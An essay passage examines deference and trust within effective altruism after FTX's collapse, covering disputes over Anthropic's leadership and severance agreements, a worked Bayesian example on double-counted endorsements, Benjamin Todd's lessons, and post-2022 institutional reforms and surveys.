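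Lukas Gloor, who had criticised Anthropic's evasiveness, disagreed with part of this. He thought FTX would probably have gone very differently with the same staff and a more honest leader, and he objected to assuming that anyone who has gained great power must be corrupt. He argued that if effective altruists refused all power, they could only criticise from outside. Power by itself is poor evidence of corruption, but misjudging a leader's character does much more harm when that leader is powerful.

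Anthropic's severance agreements are more serious. Some barred former employees from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed to this. Anthropic changed course in July 2024, after Habryka made the practice public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and he expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka called this a straightforward lie, and Nanda confirmed that his own agreement had very explicitly forbidden him to mention it. The critics' account is more convincing. Such clauses are particularly harmful in a trust network, because former employees are among the few people who can correct a leader's reputation. Soares had not asked his friend for details about Alameda partly because he believed the friend had signed something similar.

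In 2026 Bensinger accused Dario Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy of playing down the dangers of AI. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and that Karnofsky had called the situation terrifying. Alexander also thought the world would be worse off without Anthropic, because the race would be among companies that cared less about safety. Bensinger answered that Amodei gave his figure only when asked on stage, and that most people would not know what "badly" meant. He wanted to judge Anthropic by the average of its statements, weighted by prominence, and found that average far too reassuring.

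Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, thought both men were confused about who believed what. He called the description of Open Philanthropy's staff a caricature but thought parts of it fit Anthropic. He thinks Amodei has been reasonably honest in public, because Amodei really believes the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 5%. Shlegeris considers that belief indefensible. If he is right, checking whether Amodei is honest would not protect anyone, because a sincere leader can still be wrong about the danger.

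Bensinger apologised for sloppy wording, and Alexander withdrew a claim that MIRI was deliberately undermining other safety advocates. Alexander described Amodei as somewhere between a friend, an ally of convenience and a negotiating partner. Few people in EA spoke of Bankman-Fried so coolly in 2021. Alexander's attitude is safer because people don't usually take a negotiating partner's assurances on trust.

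### Staff, shares and control

During the same exchange, Habryka estimated that about 55% of EA's safety talent works at Anthropic, based on spreadsheets in which he had counted people over several years and weighted them by ability. He added that working for a company is about the strongest common form of deference. Another participant doubted the figure, especially if it included people outside technical work, and argued that Anthropic's leaders hold very different views from most effective altruists who work on AI safety. The weighting depends on judgment, so the figure is best taken as an informed guess. Even a third would be a remarkably large share for one employer, and far more people than the few dozen who worked at Alameda in 2018.

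However, employees do not always defer. Samin himself reports that when Anthropic's leaders opposed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024, staff pushed back and the company softened its position. Staff have also described meetings where colleagues asked Amodei hard questions and he answered convincingly. A sceptic replied that if Amodei is good at reassuring clever people, they learn little from feeling reassured. The warning is fair, but it applies to every persuasive leader, including honest ones. It would help if he gave answers that people outside the meetings could check.

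There is also much more money at stake. In 2025, when Anthropic was worth an estimated $61.5 billion, one commenter guessed that shareholders sympathetic to EA held $5 billion to $30 billion or more. By comparison, the Future Fund gave away about $160 million in total. Another commenter worried that charities hoping for some of this wealth would go easy on Anthropic and be hard on OpenAI, and that outsiders would discount whatever people in EA said about either company.

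Anthropic's founders have apparently pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which makes greed a less likely motive. But Bankman-Fried had also promised to give away his fortune, and the halo effect around him began with his generosity.

The pledges make greed a less likely motive, but Bankman-Fried had also promised to give his fortune away, and the halo effect around him began with his generosity. The trust is a real check on paper, and a stronger one than any at FTX. But OpenAI's board also had strong powers on paper, and nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff would accept a decision to remove Amodei.

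### Checking in place of trusting

The main wrongdoing at FTX was a crime that only four people knew about. Most of the complaints against Anthropic concern choices it made in public, such as rewriting a policy, or promises whose meaning people dispute. Outsiders could compare the two versions of the policy, and critics who did so found real changes. Independent judgment is therefore more useful for judging Anthropic than it was for FTX, where outsiders who thought for themselves still saw almost no risk.

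Checking works less well for what the company does not publish, including how closely it monitors its own models. Outsiders have started to check this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good report. He expects the pressure to come from outsiders who compare companies' reports. He also says that after Anthropic published an account of its safeguards in 2025, colleagues discussing a change to them often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. His description of those discussions is an insider's testimony, but anyone can read the reports themselves.

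Even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell how much risk a model poses. Anthropic says that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, and that it therefore can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk of helping someone make a weapon. But those tests do not establish that the risk is high, and longer studies finish only after more powerful models have come out. Amodei's honesty would not resolve this uncertainty. A published review can at least show readers how large it is, which a friend's assurance about his character cannot do.

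## When to rely on other people's judgment

Published reports can replace trust only if people read them and form their own opinions. Eli Tyre, who had spent years around AI safety organisations, thought many people in effective altruism no longer did this. In a late 2023 comment on a public dialogue about integrity in AI policy work, he wrote that the movement had promised careful research into how to do good but had "collapsed into a deferral network" in which people largely took their ideas from whoever had the highest status.

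Tyre described young people who want to reduce the risks from AI but cannot tell which work is helping. They notice who the community admires and support whatever those people favour. Some campaigned for a political candidate they knew little about, except that he was an effective altruist. Others took jobs at AI organisations because 80,000 Hours recommended them, without knowing much about what the organisations did.

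Tyre had done the same. For several years he helped recruit people for a secret research programme without even basic information about it or the expertise to judge its quality. He deferred to someone who in turn deferred to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Tyre admired Yudkowsky's philosophy and was eager to join an effort to save the world. Good philosophy is a reason to respect its author, but it is weak evidence about the quality of research that outsiders can't see.

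Nobody in this story was lying, so better judges of honesty would not have helped. Tyre said the movement had helped create both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he was unsure whether that had been good or bad for the world. If Habryka's estimate of how many safety researchers work at Anthropic is even roughly right, the answer matters a great deal. But Tyre's account is one insider's impression, and he gave no figures for how common such deference is.

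### Two kinds of belief

Some effective altruists try to keep track of when they defer to others by separating two kinds of belief. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments alone. An all-things-considered view is what the person believes after also giving weight to other people's opinions.

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, gave both his own view and his all-things-considered view when he responded to Yudkowsky's claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Since 2010, his own view of the arguments has been that if anyone builds it under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose most of their power. In his all-things-considered view, he also considers comparisons with other kinds of event and partly defers to many other people who have thought about the question. That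 view is less certain, and in it he has not consistently considered this outcome probable.

When Muehlhauser decides what to do, he should use his all-things-considered view, because ignoring other informed people's judgment would discard evidence. But someone gathering expert opinions should ask for his independent impression. His all-things-considered view already includes other experts' opinions, so averaging it with theirs would count those opinions twice.

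An opinion can mislead when people pass it on without their reasons. Some former Alameda employees, for example, came round to Bankman-Fried partly because investors had vetted FTX. A friend who heard only their new opinion would have taken it as first-hand evidence in Bankman-Fried's favour. The friend would have learned much more from hearing what they had seen for themselves and why they had changed their minds.

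Even people who form their impressions independently can make the same mistake. Two people who read the same persuasive essay may each check the argument and miss the same flaw.

### Counting endorsements

An invented example shows how much double counting can matter. Suppose someone starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a leader is trustworthy, an 80% chance, and each endorsement is twice as likely if he is trustworthy as if he is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, each independent endorsement doubles the odds, so five raise them to 128 to 1. But if all five people are repeating one person's opinion, the odds should double only once, to 8 to 1.

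If a warning is three times as likely when the leader is untrustworthy as when he is trustworthy, receiving it cuts the odds that he is trustworthy to a third of what they were.

| Separate opinions behind the five endorsements | Odds that he is trustworthy | Chance that he is not | Chance after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 128 to 1 | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Two | 16 to 1 | 5.9% | 16% |
| One | 8 to 1 | 11% | 27% |

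Someone who mistakes one opinion for five will therefore put the risk at 2.3% when it is 27%. Keeping the leader on the home page might seem reasonable at 2.3% but would be reckless at 27%. The mistake also makes people slow to learn. Two independent warnings of this strength are enough to make it more likely than not that the leader is untrustworthy when the starting odds are 8 to 1, but it takes five when they are 128 to 1.

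The example's exact figures matter less than its assumptions. It treats a repeated endorsement as worthless, although people may repeat an opinion partly because it fits their own experience. It also treats the warning as independent, but real warnings can overlap just as praise does. The managers who left Alameda had worked together and jointly written down their accusations, so three of them would not count as three wholly independent witnesses.

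The example also assumes that the listener is as likely to hear criticism as praise. In EA, praise was public and complaints were mostly private, so hearing no complaints meant little. An endorsement is also evidence of trustworthiness only if untrustworthy people find it harder to get than trustworthy people do. A skilled liar may charm five people who have never met, in which case their independence doesn't help. MacAskill heard only good things about Nishad Singh, who turned out to be part of the fraud.

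### Todd's rules

In 2023, Benjamin Todd published a list of lessons he had learned, including "don't defer to someone solely because they're an EA". He suggested looking for expertise in the particular subject or assessing the arguments directly. On matters outside EA's specialities, such as running an organisation or estimating the likelihood of fraud, he preferred conventional wisdom and base rates.

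Todd still thought that the typical effective altruist was probably more trustworthy than average. But he believed that the movement also attracted a minority of ambitious people who were reckless or deceptive, and who were hard to identify. He decided to act as if they made up more than 1% of the community, and to assume that effective altruists were no more trustworthy than anyone else. He thought members could still cooperate by default, rather than treat each other with suspicion, as long as someone checked people in influential positions.

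He also recommended looking harder at allies who seem to be doing unusually well. People want their side to be winning, so they are least likely to question the successes that most need checking. He was correcting his own mistake, since in 2021 he had called Bankman-Fried's success a reason to aim high.

Todd wanted people to take small concerns about someone's character more seriously and to share them more readily, even if that meant more gossip. The harm from that gossip could be considerable. Suppose that 1% of people are dangerous, and that 60% of them and 10% of everyone else attract small concerns. Only about 6% of the people who attract concerns would then be dangerous. A single small concern would justify asking around, but not excluding anyone.

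Todd became more sceptical of plans that need people in powerful posts to make the right decision at a crucial moment, including at AI labs. Such plans depend on those people having good character, which he now thought was harder to judge. He did not reject the plans altogether, but he also did not expect decent colleagues to restrain a strong-willed leader, though many people who join an AI lab to improve it presumably hope for this.

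One reader thought screening for integrity was the wrong approach, because it does nothing once a dishonest person has passed. The reader preferred to assume that anyone might act badly and to design organisations accordingly. Todd largely agreed about governance, but organisations still have to choose whom to put in charge, and they need some way of judging the candidates.

### The case for deferring

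Someone who tried to check every claim about malaria nets and AI before acting would never act. Most people also lack the training to check such claims well, so their own conclusions may be worse than a competent stranger's. They can often do better by finding out who has relevant knowledge, whether those people reached their conclusions independently, and what they stand to gain.

Todd also argued that misjudging a financier is weak evidence of poor judgment in one's own field. He wrote that it would make no sense to dismiss a pandemic researcher's warnings because the researcher had failed to notice that their partner was cheating. The economist Tyler Cowen drew nearly the opposite lesson. He observed that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund had foreseen the threat to the fund itself, so he doubted their ability to predict far more distant and complex threats to humanity.

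Todd's argument is stronger on FTX, since professional investors and traders missed the fraud too. But his analogy is too generous to forecasters of AI risk. Pandemic researchers can test their methods against past outbreaks, whereas people predicting the effects of superintelligence have no earlier cases to learn from. That is a reason to examine their arguments closely, whether or not they were wrong about Bankman-Fried. Todd was unsure how much the affair should lower his opinion of the community's judgment in general.

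EV's experience with its lawyers shows that people can defer to experts and still question them. After FTX failed, the lawyers strongly advised EV's staff and trustees not to speak about it publicly. Robinson explains in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that EV largely complied because its leaders had little legal experience and no time to acquire it. When they pressed the lawyers for their reasoning, they often found that the advice was too broad, and they gradually relaxed the restrictions. They could have questioned the advice sooner, even though they could not have done the lawyers' job themselves. Robinson is still unsure whether the strict policy was a mistake, but he thinks it damaged trust in EA's leaders.

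### Better reasoning and better institutions

In early 2023, about ten effective altruists anonymously published a critique that they had mostly written before FTX collapsed. They argued that the movement tries to improve each member's reasoning but neglects how members reason together. They cited research on collective intelligence and thought a community's make-up, power structure and customs matter more than how well individuals avoid bias. They also thought the movement treats intelligence as a single scale, which encourages people to defer to whoever seems to rank highest.

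Their best evidence concerns a contest for criticism of EA held before the collapse. One entrant warned about conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, but used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career. The essay didn't win a prize. Someone else posted a comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, received many downvotes and eventually deleted it. So at least two people had formed their own opinions, but the community gave them little reason to share them. Soares reasoned carefully and had heard serious complaints, but he didn't piece them together or pass them on.

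The critics wanted every user of the EA Forum to have an equal vote, since some users' votes counted up to 16 times as much as others'. They also recommended the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their own estimates. Anonymity gives participants less reason to follow the most famous person in the group.

In 2026, a former manager at CEA gave another example of an institutional problem. From 2018 to 2021 the manager ran a programme that funded organisers of local EA groups and judged the organisers mainly by whether group members went on to potentially high-impact jobs. The organisers often gave members career advice, so they had a financial reason to steer people towards careers that CEA already approved of, and better reasoning would not have removed that incentive.

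The anonymous critics relied heavily on their own experience, which their anonymity makes harder to check. Their reforms also seem unlikely to have exposed the fraud. Todd pointed out that the Future Fund was already EA's strongest promoter of decentralised grant-making, and he did not think more democratic funding would have made much difference. Equal votes might have kept the warning about Bankman-Fried visible longer, but readers would still have had to act on it.

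### What has changed since 2022

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, surveyed 1,312 people with CEA in December 2022. It found that 31% had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders. Some 48% said the crisis had given them concerns about the leaders of organisations such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, but only 25% had new concerns about EA's principles. Large majorities still tended to trust each of the three organisations. The most engaged members were more worried about leaders than other respondents.

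The organisation surveyed the community again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, with 398 respondents. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) reported in *Updates on community health survey results* that trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy was slightly lower, with no reliable change for 80,000 Hours. Most respondents still trusted all three. In the same survey, 46% wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, and 41% agreed that EA had a "vacuum of leadership". One participant in the discussion of the results gave little weight to the 41% figure because the question was somewhat leading.

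Both samples probably contain too many committed members and too few people who had left in disgust, so they may understate the loss of trust. Too few people took both surveys to track how individuals' trust had changed.

There is better evidence that organisations changed. Robinson reports that by October 2024 EV had replaced every member of both its boards and appointed chief executives. Previously the boards had made the major decisions themselves. Board members now declare conflicts of interest whenever they vote, and staff can report concerns anonymously. In 2022 some of EV's projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. EV now has rules against this, which help even when everyone has misjudged the donor.

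EV also checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000 and considers character more than it used to. At least one project decided not to approach a potential donor as a result. But Robinson thinks these checks would probably not have exposed FTX, because the database EV uses relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct.

Some members doubt that this amounts to reform. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* objects to counting EV's new boards as evidence, because Kagan had resigned over what she saw as a lack of reform. Robinson also wrote a Washington Post opinion article headlined "After Bankman-Fried, effective altruists won't be fooled again", which promised more than donor checks can deliver. When CEA's communications team listed the article in *Recent and upcoming media related to EA*, a commenter replied that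 it "rings quite hollow".

The break-up of EV has continued. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it had become independent, with a board of directors for its company and a board of trustees for its charity. EV UK (2025), the British charity, said in its accounts for the year to June 2025 that it expected to finish separating its other projects in the coming year and eventually to close. Separation means a lawsuit against one project no longer threatens the others, but it does less to loosen the trust network, since all three of 80,000 Hours' new trustees worked at EV, CEA or Longview Philanthropy.

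It is unclear whether effective altruists now defer less. Robinson deliberately left wider cultural lessons out of his account. The surveys measured trust, but someone who trusts leaders less may still follow their career advice for lack of a better guide. In the second survey, Moss and his colleagues counted unwarranted deference among the complaints people volunteered, but grouped it with overconfidence and other faults of reasoning. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*, a report on 2025, describes the largest EA Global conference so far, but attendance doesn't show how people form their beliefs. The former CEA manager thinks that members increasingly agree because of social pressure and selection, but this is again one insider's impression. Researchers could test it by asking people for both kinds of belief on the same question, as Muehlhauser volunteered his, and repeating the survey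 over several years.
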